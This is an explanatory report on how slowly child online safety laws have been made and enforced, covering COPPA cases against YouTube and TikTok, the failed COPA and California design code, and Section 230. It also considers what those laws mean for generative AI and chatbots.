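# Lessons for AI from two decades of slow child online safety regulation

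## What regulatory delay means and how to measure it

Child online safety regulation governs what data internet services may collect from users under 18, what material and which strangers those users may encounter, and how far the services may go to keep them online. The United States passed an early law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, in 1998. Britain, the European Union and Australia have since passed their own, and all four must now decide how their laws apply to generative AI, software that produces text, images or conversation on request.

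Child online safety rules are often criticized for coming late. Facebook opened in 2004 and Instagram in 2010, yet *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, still found that Congress had not passed a single law to protect children from addictive social media. The early dates for chatbots look similar. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and introduced parental controls almost three years later. *Open Problem* (Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen, 2026) presents that gap alongside a survey of more than 25,000 children aged 9 to 16 in the European Union, 72% of whom had used generative AI in the past month.

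"Late" depends on which two days one counts between, though, and people who make the complaint often count between different ones.

### Three lags and their sum

Regulatory lag is the time from a kind of service reaching the public to the enforcement of a binding rule against a major provider of it. It is the sum of three shorter periods:

- Legislative lag runs from public launch to the enactment of a rule that covers the service.
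- Commencement lag runs from enactment to the day the duties apply.
- Enforcement lag runs from the day the duties apply to the first penalty or binding order against a major provider.

In an invented example, an app for live video chat between strangers, the first of its kind, opens to the public on 1 March 2010. Parliament enacts a law that covers it on 1 September 2016. The duties apply from 1 September 2018, and the regulator fines the largest provider on 1 March 2021. The legislative lag is 6.5 years, the commencement lag is 2 years and the enforcement lag is 2.5 years, which add up to a regulatory lag of 11 years.

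Splitting the total is useful because different people control the parts. Legislators are responsible for the legislative lag. They usually set the commencement lag deliberately, to give regulators time to write guidance and companies time to rebuild their products. The enforcement lag depends on regulators, courts and the companies' lawyers. Milton Friedman similarly divided delay in economic policy into the time it takes to recognise a need, the time it takes to act on it, and the time before the action has an effect.

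Unlike the invented statute, a real one can have several commencement lags. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date of general application, but December 2027 or August 2028 for the duties on high-risk systems. The commencement lag is therefore about two years for some duties and up to four for others, so a figure for it is meaningful only if it specifies the duty.

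Sometimes a rule is older than the service it applies to. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that this is normal, because the general law of injury, contract and fraud already covers most of what a new technology can do to people. Where that holds, the legislative and commencement lags are zero and the whole delay is enforcement lag. But Section 230, the US statute that shields platforms from most liability for what users post, can block a claim that general law would otherwise allow. Where nobody has yet penalised a major provider, the enforcement lag has not ended, so any figure for it is a minimum.

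### Where the clock starts and stops

In a fuller history of the invented app, surveys first show three in ten children using it on 1 March 2013. The regulator publishes its first official warning on 1 March 2015, opens a formal investigation of the largest provider on 1 March 2019, and fines a small rival on 1 March 2020. On 1 March 2023, the largest provider loses its last appeal against the 2021 fine. The table gives the delay in years for each pair of dates.

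| Clock starts at | Investigation opens | Small rival fined | Largest provider fined | Fine upheld on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public launch | 9 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Mass use by children | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| First official warning | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The same events can give a delay of anywhere from 4 to 13 years, depending on the start and end dates chosen. A regulator defending its record could accurately cite 4 years, and a campaigner could just as accurately cite 13.

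Counting from the first official warning makes inattentive agencies look fast. If an agency takes a decade to notice a problem and a year to act on it, its measured delay is one year. This starting point has some appeal, since it is hard to blame a government for ignoring what it did not know, but it leaves out the time before effects become reliably visible. Liu, who writes about robots, calls this time observational lag and treats it as a delay in its own right. Mass use is closer to what matters for children, but its date depends on an arbitrary threshold and on surveys that may not exist for the early years, whereas launch dates are on the public record.

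The end of the lag is as hard to define. Under Liu's test, the lag ends when an enforceable obligation changes or a formal review opens. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) similarly dates the start of enforcement under Britain's Online Safety Act to July 2025, when the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its first investigations. An investigation can end without any action, however. Voluntary changes such as ChatGPT's parental controls may help children a good deal, but the company can reverse them.

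In this report, regulatory delay therefore runs from the public launch of a kind of service to the first penalty or binding order against a major provider. A major provider is one that serves a large share of the children who use that kind of service. A court-approved settlement counts if it includes a penalty or injunctive terms, which order the provider to change its conduct. A fine counts from the day the regulator imposes it, whatever happens on appeal. Some kinds of service have no clear launch date, so the date chosen for them needs to be stated.

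This rule is strict about when a delay starts but lenient about when it ends. Any fine, even a trivial one, counts as the end of the delay, though a fine of any size doesn't prove that the product became safer.

### Exposure before regulation

Counting from launch treats a year in which hardly any child used a service like a year in which most did. Exposure before regulation corrects for that. Let *u*(*t*) be the share of children who use the service at time *t*, let *t*₀ be the launch and *t*₁ the day the duties apply. Exposure is the area under the usage curve between the two dates:

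$$X = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} u(t)\,dt$$

The unit of exposure is user-years per child. If half of all children use a service for four years before any duty applies, exposure is two user-years per child.

Suppose use of the invented app rises in a straight line from zero at launch to 60% of children six years later, on 1 March 2016, and then stays level. The six years of growth contribute 1.8 user-years (half of 6 × 0.6), and the two and a half years on the plateau, up to 1 September 2018, contribute another 1.5, for a total of 3.3. An app that reaches 60% within a single year and then stays level builds up the same 3.3 user-years in six years instead of eight and a half. Legislators could therefore act two and a half years sooner after the faster app's launch and leave children no better off on this measure.

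The closest published work is Kim's (2026) simulation in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*. Kim models the spread of the technology and the reach of institutions as two S-shaped curves, and defines the social burden as the area between them where technology is ahead. The baseline follows the AI Act, which entered into force about 610 days after ChatGPT's launch and then had a two-year rollout. In the simulation, starting a year earlier cuts the burden by 64.2%, and finishing the rollout in one year instead of two cuts it by 30.3%.

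That two-to-one advantage is mostly built into the model. The midpoint of Kim's institutional curve is the start date plus half the rollout, so starting a year earlier brings the midpoint forward by a year, while shortening the rollout by a year brings it forward by six months. The technology curve is based on computing power, which Kim assumes doubles every six months, rather than on the number of users, and Kim warns against reading the percentages as predictions. The asymmetry disappears with exposure as defined above, because duties begin on a particular day, and cutting a year from either the legislative lag or the commencement lag brings that day forward by the same amount. In the invented case, either cut saves 0.6 user-years per child.

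Shortening the enforcement lag by a year does not reduce the measured total. This is a real weakness, because children keep using providers that ignore their duties. The measure also leaves out hours of use and harm, so a child who opens an app once a month can count the same as one who spends every evening on it. The data are thin too. The 72% figure for European children is one point on a curve, and the area under the curve depends on all the earlier points.

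### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Scholars of law and technology have two standard explanations for long lags. One is the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as "the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change". One of the works it cites for the idea is by the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, who was wary of describing law and technology as being in a race. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she found writers describing law as falling behind railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation and the internet, and objected that the metaphor treats law and technology as if each were at a measurable stage of progress. Her own explanation is narrower. New technology lets people do new things, which creates four kinds of legal problem: a possible need for special laws, uncertainty about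 how old rules apply, old rules that cover too much or too little, and old rules that are no longer justified.

Existing rules may fail to cover chatbots, or it may be unclear how to apply them. More than 20 US states require age checks on websites where a substantial portion of the content, typically a third, is pornographic. Tech Policy Press points out that a chatbot has no fixed body of content from which to calculate that share, so a rule in that form covers too little. In Britain, Ofcom said that the Online Safety Act applied to chatbots but conceded that it had not settled how to turn the Act's duties into workable rules for them. The distinction matters for measuring delay because uncertainty tends to lengthen the enforcement lag, whereas a rule that misses a new service requires new legislation.

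Agencies themselves have also become slower. Dickinson describes the "ossification" of US rulemaking, in which required analyses, executive review and the expectation of lawsuits accumulate until officials write rules to withstand a court challenge, or stop making rules.

The other explanation comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology. In a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), he argues that in a technology's early stages, when control is possible, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify it. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". A parliament that could pass laws immediately would solve the pacing problem but still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know what the laws should say.

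Hallitschke and colleagues suggest that habit might be one way the problems caused by late control build up with children. They cite a Common Sense Media survey in which more than half of the children who had a child-centred AI platform still used other platforms most often. Estonia gave students a national learning app about three years after ChatGPT's launch, but they kept using other tools more, complaining that the app asked too many questions. Lock-in could explain both findings, but the children's versions may simply be less useful, in which case launching them earlier would not have helped. Hallitschke and colleagues call lock-in an open problem that nobody has yet measured systematically.

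Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he recommended preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Writers on responsible innovation who cite him have adopted this advice, but Genus and Stirling think these writers undervalue his other strategies, such as keeping a range of technical options open so that nobody has to rely on a single technology. Genus and Stirling also note that knowledge about a class of similar decisions can help regulators avoid big mistakes before they understand a particular technology. Two decades of social media regulation might provide that kind of knowledge for regulating chatbots.

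### What some delay buys

Part of any lag is due process: consultation before a rule, notice before the duties apply, and a hearing before a fine. Another part can be learning. Dickinson argues against haste using the example of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to target a narrow class of computer hackers. Amendments in 1996 extended it to practically any machine on the internet and added a private right of action, which lets injured people sue without waiting for a regulator. The law could then plausibly be read to mean that an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy was breaking federal law. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021.

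It is a good example of a law outgrowing its purpose, but it gives weaker support to Dickinson's remedy of leaving adaptation to general law and the courts, because the courts took decades to settle the point.

Poorly targeted rules can also push children to less safe places online. Tech Policy Press reports that after Louisiana and other states required age checks for pornography, some users hid their location with VPNs and others went to sites that ignored the law.

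Delaying regulation helps only if someone uses the time to gather evidence. Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias argued in *Science* in 2025 that research on digital harms moves too slowly for governments to hold companies to account, according to *Harmful effects of digital tech* from St John's College, Cambridge. The University of Cambridge says they propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence", under which regulators would need less proof to start trying out interventions if a company obstructs independent research and hides its own safety tests. This would remove a company's incentive to withhold information. It would not improve the evidence itself, and Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, want researchers to fix the recurring faults of social media studies before a wave of work on children and AI repeats them.

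### Age assurance, duties of care, design rules and codes

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range, such as checking identity documents or estimating age from a face or behaviour. For most of the internet's history, platforms have just asked users how old they are. *Children Are Not the Enemy* (2026) traces this practice to the 1998 US statute, which set a threshold at age 13. Many platforms complied by barring younger children and taking users' word for their age.

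A duty of care legally requires a provider to take reasonable steps to protect its users from foreseeable harm. The duty applies to how the company runs its service, so a single bad post does not necessarily breach it. A company that never looked for obvious risks may be in breach even if it is not liable for any particular illegal post.

Age-appropriate design means building a service so that its defaults and features suit the children likely to use it. In practice, people argue about features such as endless scrolling and constant notifications, and about who can contact a child by default. A company can meet some of the demands for such design by changing the product for everyone, without finding out which users are children.

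A statutory code is a set of detailed rules that a regulator makes or registers under a power in a statute. The regulator can revise it without waiting for a new act of parliament, which should help when the technology changes. But a code requires a second round of drafting after the statute is enacted, and when the statute's duties depend on the code, that drafting time becomes part of the commencement lag.

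## The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, 1998 to 2026

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) limits what websites and apps may do with personal data from children under 13 in the United States. Congress passed it in October 1998, before YouTube or Facebook existed, so there was nominally no legislative lag for either. Yet both operated for well over a decade before anyone enforced COPPA against them.

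### Consent, coverage and safe harbors

In March 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, surveyed more than 1,400 commercial websites to see what they told visitors about data collection. About 212 of them seemed to be for children and teenagers under 16. In June the FTC asked Congress for a law, and Congress passed one four months later.

Most of the duties COPPA places on operators involve parents. According to the FTC's *Implementing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act* (2007), an operator must post a privacy notice and obtain "verifiable parental consent" before it collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information. Parents can review the data and demand its deletion. The operator must also keep the data secure, and it can't require a child to disclose more information than is needed to take part in a game or contest.

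How rigorously an operator must verify parental consent depends on what it does with the data. If it uses the data only internally, an email to the parent and a later follow-up are enough. If it discloses the data, it needs a more reliable method, such as a signed form, a credit card transaction or a phone call to trained staff. The FTC planned to end the email option in April 2002 because it expected better electronic methods to exist by then. Those methods did not appear in time, so the FTC extended the option to 2005 and then, in 2006, indefinitely.

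COPPA applies to services "directed to children" and to general-audience services with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC judges whether a service is directed to children from its overall character, including its subject matter, its advertising, any animated characters and evidence about who uses it.

Companies can also join a "safe harbor", an FTC-approved industry programme with its own rules. In most circumstances, members face discipline from the programme instead of a formal FTC investigation. The FTC had approved seven programmes by 2018, but the programmes themselves still need oversight. One withdrew in 2021 after FTC staff said they planned to recommend revoking its approval. Another ended the games company Miniclip's membership in 2015, and the FTC alleged that Miniclip kept claiming to be a member until mid-2019.

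### Why it paid not to ask

Under the FTC's guidance, a general-audience service acquires actual knowledge when it learns a child's age or grade, for example from a registration form or a parent. A service that wasn't directed to children could therefore admit any number of ten-year-olds without taking on COPPA's duties, as long as it never asked their ages and nobody told it. If it asked for birth dates and let the same children in, it would be breaking the law. The FTC alleged that the social network Xanga had done this, and Xanga paid $1 million in 2006.

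For services that did ask users' ages, the test made it safest to bar anyone who gave an age under 13. Companies treated a child who entered an earlier birth year as a teenager. The FTC knew that children did this, and advised sites to let users enter any birth year, to avoid explaining why they were asking, and to set a cookie so that a rejected child couldn't try another date.

When the FTC reviewed the rule in 2005, it asked about children giving false ages. Only five commenters addressed the subject, and none offered data on how often children lied. Two said lying was not a problem in practice. The FTC concluded in 2007 that neither the Act nor the rule needed changing. However, it said that age verification technology had not kept pace, and that general-audience sites appealing to younger children increased the need for it.

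The knowledge test had a reasonable justification at the time. A stricter test, covering any service that should have known it had child users, might have pushed sites to collect identity documents from everyone, and the tools for doing that were poor. But the knowledge test gave the companies with the most child users the least reason to count them. It is harder to establish how many companies deliberately avoided asking users' ages, because their motives usually aren't visible.

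An age check may itself collect a child's data before a parent has consented, so a cautious company could see checking as a legal risk. In February 2026, the FTC said it would not bring COPPA cases against certain services that collect children's data solely to verify age, according to *FTC Backs Age Verification Use With New Enforcement Stance* (Grande, 2026). This policy reduces the legal risk of checking ages but does not require services to do it. A service that learns a user is ten must still obtain parental consent or stop collecting the child's data.

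### Twenty-eight cases in two decades

The FTC published its rule in November 1999, and the duties applied from 21 April 2000, a year and a half after the Act became law. A year later, the FTC announced its first three penalty cases, against the operators of Girlslife.com, Bigmailbox.com and Insidetheweb.com, who paid a total of $100,000.

Enforcement came quickly by the standards of this field, but the targets were mostly minor players online. A popcorn company paid $10,000 over its Jolly Time website, and the maker of Etch A Sketch paid $35,000. Hershey, a very large company but not a large internet service, paid $85,000. Penalties gradually rose, and the FTC later obtained $1 million from Sony BMG over its music fan sites and $3 million from the operators of 20 online virtual worlds. By October 2018, when the law turned 20, the FTC had brought 28 cases and collected just over $10 million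 in penalties, or about $360,000 a case.

One reason for the limited enforcement was a shortage of staff. The FTC's 2022 *Federal Trade Commission Report to Congress on COPPA Staffing, Enforcement and Remedies* put COPPA work at the equivalent of 9 to 11 full-time staff, with no unit working only on COPPA. Over the preceding five years, the FTC had 80 formal investigations open and announced 11 cases. The Act gives private parties no right to sue. State attorneys general may sue, but the FTC knew of no state that had done so by 2007. Dozens of states later took Meta to trial partly on COPPA claims.

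Many of the companies the FTC pursued couldn't pay in full. The FTC suspended all but $150,000 of the $4 million penalty it agreed with the app developer HyperBeard. The makers of Recolor, a colouring app, paid $100,000 of a $3 million penalty. In 2025, the FTC suspended all of a $500,000 penalty against the Chinese toymaker Apitor. Headline totals for COPPA penalties therefore overstate what companies paid.

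Since 2018, penalties against companies that can pay have become much larger. YouTube and its owner Google agreed to pay $170 million in 2019. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $275 million in 2022, and Disney $10 million in 2025. The number of cases has grown more slowly. After the first 28 cases under the rule, there were eight more by May 2022. At least ten more followed by the end of 2025, including those against Epic, Microsoft, Amazon, TikTok and Disney, bringing the total to at least 46.

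The COPPA rule is a statutory code, so the FTC can amend it without Congress. In 2013 it extended the definition of personal information to photos, video and audio containing a child's image or voice, to location data, and to cookies and similar identifiers that track a user across websites. The next amendment began with a review in 2019, and the FTC published the changes in April 2025. They became enforceable on 22 April 2026, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026). Updating the existing rule therefore took seven years, whereas Congress passed the original law four months after the FTC asked for one.

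### YouTube's fourteen years

YouTube launched its public beta in May 2005, more than six years after COPPA was enacted and five years after its duties took effect. The settlement with Google came in September 2019. Measured from that launch, the legislative and commencement lags are zero, and the enforcement lag accounts for the entire 14.3-year regulatory lag.

Attributing so much of the delay to enforcement is a little unfair to the FTC. Its complaint concerned the identifiers that Google used to track viewers of children's channels and show them targeted advertising. Before July 2013, the rule did not generally treat such identifiers as personal information unless a company linked them to something like a name or email address. If the 2013 amendment is the relevant rule, YouTube ran for 8.2 years before the duty applied, and the enforcement lag was 6.2 years. The total is still 14.3 years,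 but a good part of it is then due to rule-making rather than enforcement.

The knowledge test also made the case harder to prove. Because YouTube called itself a general-audience service, the FTC had to show that it knew which channels were for children. The complaint relied partly on Google's sales pitches to toy companies, which promoted YouTube as a leading way to reach young children. The FTC would have had more difficulty proving knowledge against a company that was more careful about what it told advertisers.

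Measuring exposure before regulation misses much of this delay. If the 1998 law covered YouTube from its launch, the measured exposure is zero, no matter how many children watched over the next 14 years. If YouTube's duty under the law began in 2013, the measure includes the first eight years of viewing but leaves out the next six.

A long delay wasn't inevitable. Musical.ly, a short-video app that ByteDance bought and folded into TikTok, launched in 2014. The FTC settled with it for $5.7 million in February 2019, less than five years later.

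The changes that the YouTube settlement required may have mattered more than the money. Google had to build a system in which everyone who posts a video states whether it is for children, and YouTube has to turn off targeted advertising on videos that are. This made uploaders responsible for labelling their videos, which led to the case against Disney. The government alleged that Disney had failed to mark some videos as made for kids, and that data collection and targeted advertising stayed on as a result. Willkie (2025), a law firm, reports that more than 300 Disney videos had their labels changed. A court order approved in December 2025 requires Disney to review its labels until YouTube adopts age assurance that could serve the same purpose.

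### Whether the penalties deter

The table compares three penalties with annual revenue. The revenue figures for Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Disney come from their accounts for 2019 and 2025. The figure for TikTok comes from *Statement on the DOJ's $400 million settlement with TikTok & ByteDance* (2026) by Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children.

| Company | Penalty | Annual revenue | Time needed to earn the penalty |
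|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, advertising only | $170 million | $15 billion | 4 days |
| Alphabet as a whole | $170 million | $162 billion | 9 hours |
| Disney | $10 million | $94 billion | 1 hour |
| TikTok (proposed in 2026) | $400 million | $33 billion | 4 days |

Fairplay called the TikTok penalty "a drop in the bucket". The table shows that it was small relative to total revenue, but that isn't quite the right comparison. A company that considers only money will obey the law if *pF* > *G*, where *G* is what it expects to gain by breaking the law, *F* is the fine and *p* is the chance of having to pay it. If that chance is one in ten, a fine of $170 million outweighs gains of less than $17 million. Companies don't publish what they earn from children under 13, so outsiders can't calculate *G*. The inequality still suggests that having only ten staff is as much of a problem as small fines,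 because raising *p* works as well as raising *F*. Delay matters too, since a fine 14 years away has little effect on a decision today.

By 2007, the FTC was recommending "increasingly larger civil penalties" as a deterrent. In a 2022 report, it noted that six of the ten most recent cases under the rule had brought penalties of at least $1.5 million, and said it could do more with more resources. More recently, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the Senate that COPPA enforcement remained a priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids' Privacy Update*.

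TikTok's case is the closest thing to a test of whether penalties under COPPA deter companies. Besides the $5.7 million fine, the 2019 order required Musical.ly to obey COPPA, take down every video made by a user under 13, and either destroy data it had collected improperly or get parents' consent for it. In 2024 the Justice Department, which brings these cases in court for the FTC, sued TikTok and ByteDance for breaking both the law and the order. It alleged that they had knowingly let millions of children under 13 use a service meant for people aged 13 and over, as Biometric Update reported. It also accused them of ignoring parents' requests to delete accounts, according to *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with Justice Department over children's privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations, but if they are true, the fine and the order together failed to change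 the company's behaviour.

The Justice Department and TikTok announced a settlement in August 2026. TikTok would pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million if the court ended the 2019 order. The Justice Department (2026) called the settlement a major victory and argued that TikTok had since changed its ownership, management and privacy practices. Fairplay objected that the deal lifted TikTok's existing duties and, unlike the Epic settlement, imposed no new ones.

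The second payment, $100 million, is about seventeen times the original fine, as Constantin (2026) notes in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*. TikTok offered it to escape three more years of reporting and record-keeping duties, which were due to end in 2029, along with the order's other terms. Some of the money may have been the price of settling the whole dispute, but the offer still suggests that court supervision can cost a large company far more than the fine that comes with it.

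At a hearing on 21 September, Judge George Wu said he wouldn't end the order just because the Justice Department asked him to, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that he rejected the entire $400 million deal at that hearing. The two accounts leave it unclear whether the $300 million payment survives.

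### What COPPA covers in generative AI

COPPA covers much of what AI companies do, although it has no separate category for AI. The operator of a chatbot directed to children needs a parent's consent before collecting personal information that a child types into it. Recordings of a child's voice have counted as personal information since 2013. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant indefinitely and ignored parents' requests to delete data.

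COPPA also covers internet-connected toys. Apitor's programmable robots for children aged 6 to 14 work through a phone app. The FTC alleged that another company's software in the app collected children's locations without their parents' consent. The maker of an AI toy that sends a child's speech to an outside model provider would face similar questions about where the data goes.

Training a model on children's data can also break the law. In 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The order required the company to pay $1.5 million and destroy any models or algorithms built with data it had illegally collected from children. In 2025 the FTC amended the rule to require separate parental consent before companies disclose a child's data to others for training AI. Destroying a model is a much heavier penalty for a company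 whose main product is the model. No case has tested whether the FTC would demand this of a leading AI developer because some children's conversations had ended up in the training data.

General-purpose chatbots raise the knowledge problem in a slightly different form. A child may never enter a birth date but may well mention being in fifth grade when asking for homework help. The FTC has long treated a child's grade as information that can create actual knowledge, but its examples involved registration forms and parents' complaints. It's less clear what a company knows when its software processes such a message and no employee reads it. A developer that builds a system to estimate age from conversations might acquire knowledge about many children at once, which, under COPPA alone, is a reason not to build one.

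COPPA leaves two large gaps even when it plainly applies. First, it governs data, not what a chatbot says. A toy company could get consent from every parent, store every recording securely and comply fully while its toy gave a six-year-old dangerous advice. Second, the Act's protections stop at a child's thirteenth birthday, so a 14-year-old who spends every evening talking to a companion chatbot has no rights under it. Congress has considered extending the protections to teenagers in a bill known as COPPA 2.0.

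## US content and design laws delayed by courts and Congress

The October 1998 spending bill that contained COPPA also contained the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which regulated the sexual material that children could see. COPPA, which regulated data about children, took effect in 2000. Prosecutors never brought a case under COPA. Judges blocked it almost immediately, and it was still blocked when the government ran out of appeals in 2009.

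American law has mostly followed that pattern since. Rules about children's data take effect, though slowly, while rules about content or design tend to fail in court or in Congress.

### The Communications Decency Act

COPA was Congress's second attempt. The first, the Communications Decency Act of February 1996, made it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" messages to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material where minors could see it. Senders had a defense if they could show they had checked ages, for instance with a verified credit card. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), librarians and publishers sued, and three federal judges blocked the provisions within months.

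The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the challengers in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). Congress had not defined "indecent" and had made no exception for material that had artistic or educational value or that a parent approved of. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that a parent who emailed birth control information to a 17-year-old at college could go to prison. Age checks didn't solve the problem, because most non-commercial publishers couldn't afford them. The Court left the ban on obscene material in place because the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover obscenity.

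The justices also criticised Congress for holding no hearings on the Act's particular problems, and the government for not showing why software that parents could install themselves wouldn't be as effective. Courts later blocked COPA for the second of these reasons.

### How filters defeated COPA

Congress wrote COPA in response to the ruling. The law covered only commercial publishers on the web, defined material "harmful to minors" with a three-part test, and exempted anything of serious value to minors. The maximum penalty was a $50,000 fine and six months in prison. Publishers could avoid conviction by requiring a credit card or another proof of age.

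COPA reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), where five justices to four found that it was probably unconstitutional. Their test of "less restrictive means" works as follows:

1. The court asks whether the law restricts speech because of its content. If so, the court presumes that the law is invalid and the government has to justify it.
2. The court accepts that the government may pursue its goal, here keeping minors away from sexual material, and asks whether the law also burdens speech that adults have a right to see.
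3. The challengers propose a plausible alternative that would burden adults less.
4. The government must prove that the alternative would be less effective than the law. Proving that the law would do some good is not enough.

The ACLU's alternative to COPA was filtering software. Adults without children would not need it, and parents could turn it off for themselves, so nobody would have to give a credit card number to read lawful material. Publishers would not risk prosecution. Filters might also protect children better, because they could block foreign websites, which COPA couldn't reach, and cover email as well as the web. Some minors had their own credit cards and could pass COPA's checks. A commission that Congress had set up rated filters above age checks. The majority accepted that filters missed some pornography and blocked some innocent pages, but the government had offered no specific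 evidence that they worked less well than COPA.

Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the court should have compared filters alone with filters plus COPA. Parents could already buy filters when Congress passed COPA, and Congress had judged that they weren't enough. Breyer thought the combination would obviously protect more children. This seems logically right, but almost any restriction would pass a test that required only some added protection. The court would still need to decide how much extra protection justified the burden on adults.

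The government also argued that filters were not a real alternative because Congress could not force parents to use them. The majority replied that Congress could encourage their use and had already done so. A 2000 law required schools and libraries that took certain federal subsidies to install filters, and the Supreme Court had upheld it for libraries in 2003. So a law on what children could see online did take effect in this period, but it applied to schools and libraries that accepted federal money, not to websites.

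The 2004 decision kept a temporary block on COPA in place until a trial, partly because the evidence about filters was five years old and the technology had changed. The earlier delay had therefore led to more delay. The courts had spent much of that time on a separate question, whether COPA could rely on "community standards" when a website reaches every community at once. An appeals court ruled in 2000 that it could not, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2002. After the trial, a judge blocked COPA permanently in 2007. The Supreme Court refused the government's last appeal in January 2009, ten years and three months after Congress passed the law.

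### Section 230 and the missing lawsuits

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act survived *Reno* and now matters far more than the part the Supreme Court struck down. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In 1995, a New York court had held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. An earlier court had found that a rival, CompuServe, was not liable because it did not moderate. A company that tried to keep its boards fit for families therefore took a bigger legal risk than one that ignored them. Section 230 removed that risk and also protects services that take material down in good faith.

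Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, and in 2018 Congress removed its protection against some claims about sex trafficking. It also doesn't cover material that a company creates. A developer that wanted protection for a chatbot's replies would have to argue that someone else provided the words, which is hard to do when its own model generated them.

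Judges read the protection broadly from the start. In 1997, a federal appeals court applied it to America Online even though the victim of a hoax had complained repeatedly about the posts. In 2008, another appeals court threw out a family's case against MySpace, then a leading social network. Their daughter had joined at 13 by saying she was 18, and the family alleged that a 19-year-old who contacted her through the site later sexually assaulted her. They argued that MySpace should have taken basic precautions, such as checking ages. The court treated their claim as an attempt to hold MySpace responsible for what its users had said to each other.

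Americans usually deal with a dangerous product through injury lawsuits before legislators act. A family sues for negligence, the company has to hand over internal documents, and the prospect of damages gives other companies a reason to be careful. For social media, Section 230 often ended the case before the company had to hand over documents, so the public also learned less about what companies knew. Lawyers took many years to find a reliable way around this, which was to sue over the design of the product instead of the posts on it.

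Even if Section 230 does not block a family's lawsuit, an arbitration clause may keep it out of court. In *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, Mollenkamp (2026) reports on a Senate hearing about the gaming platform Roblox. Senator Josh Hawley said that Roblox's terms bind exploited children to settle their claims in private arbitration. Roblox answered that a company's legal position on arbitration does not reflect its safety record. Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin have introduced a bill to keep such cases in open court.

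### California's design code

In September 2022, California enacted the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, modelled on a British code. The Act covers online services that under-18s are likely to use. Companies would have to set privacy protections high by default, avoid designs that manipulate children into giving up data, and either estimate users' ages or give everyone the same protections as children. Before launching a feature, they would have to assess how it might harm children and plan how to reduce the risk. Fines could reach $7,500 per child. These requirements were due to take effect in July 2024.

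NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued in December 2022. In September 2023, Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole Act. In August 2024, the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the block on the risk assessments. It reasoned that they would in effect make companies act as censors, because companies would have to judge which lawful content might harm children and then restrict it. The court suggested less restrictive means that COPA's drafters would have recognized: encouraging voluntary filters, educating parents and enforcing existing criminal law. It sent the rest of the Act back to Freeman and told her to consider the full range of situations in which each part would apply.

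Freeman blocked the entire Act again in March 2025. She reasoned mainly that determining whether children are likely to use a service requires looking at its content, so the Act as a whole regulated content. California appealed again. Two and a half years after enactment, it had not enforced any of the Act's duties.

The objection to the assessments is strong because a company that has to report on whether its service exposes teenagers to harmful material will probably remove some lawful material to be safe. The objection seems weaker against a rule that turns off location tracking by default, which works the same way regardless of what users say. On Freeman's reasoning, that rule failed because of how the Act defined the services it covered. Legislators could redraft the definition to fix this, but opponents would sue over the new law too.

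### What Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton changed

Tech Policy Press notes that mandatory age assurance was thought for decades to be unconstitutional. That changed on 27 June 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a 2023 Texas law. The law requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors.

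Justice Clarence Thomas, who had voted against COPA in 2004, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that this power includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age. Adults have a right to see the material, but not to avoid showing their age first, so the law burdens them only incidentally. The court therefore applied a more lenient test called intermediate scrutiny, which a law passes if it serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. Texas did not have to prove that filters would work less well, which the government had failed to prove when defending COPA.

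Thomas distinguished the Texas law from the two 1990s laws, which he considered bans in effect because publishers could raise age checks only as a defence once prosecuted. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the laws were much more alike. She argued that the strict test should have applied because the Texas law burdened adults' access to lawful speech based on its content. She allowed that the law might have passed that test, but thought Texas should at least have to show that it could not protect children equally well with less burden on adults, who may fear leaving a record of what they watch.

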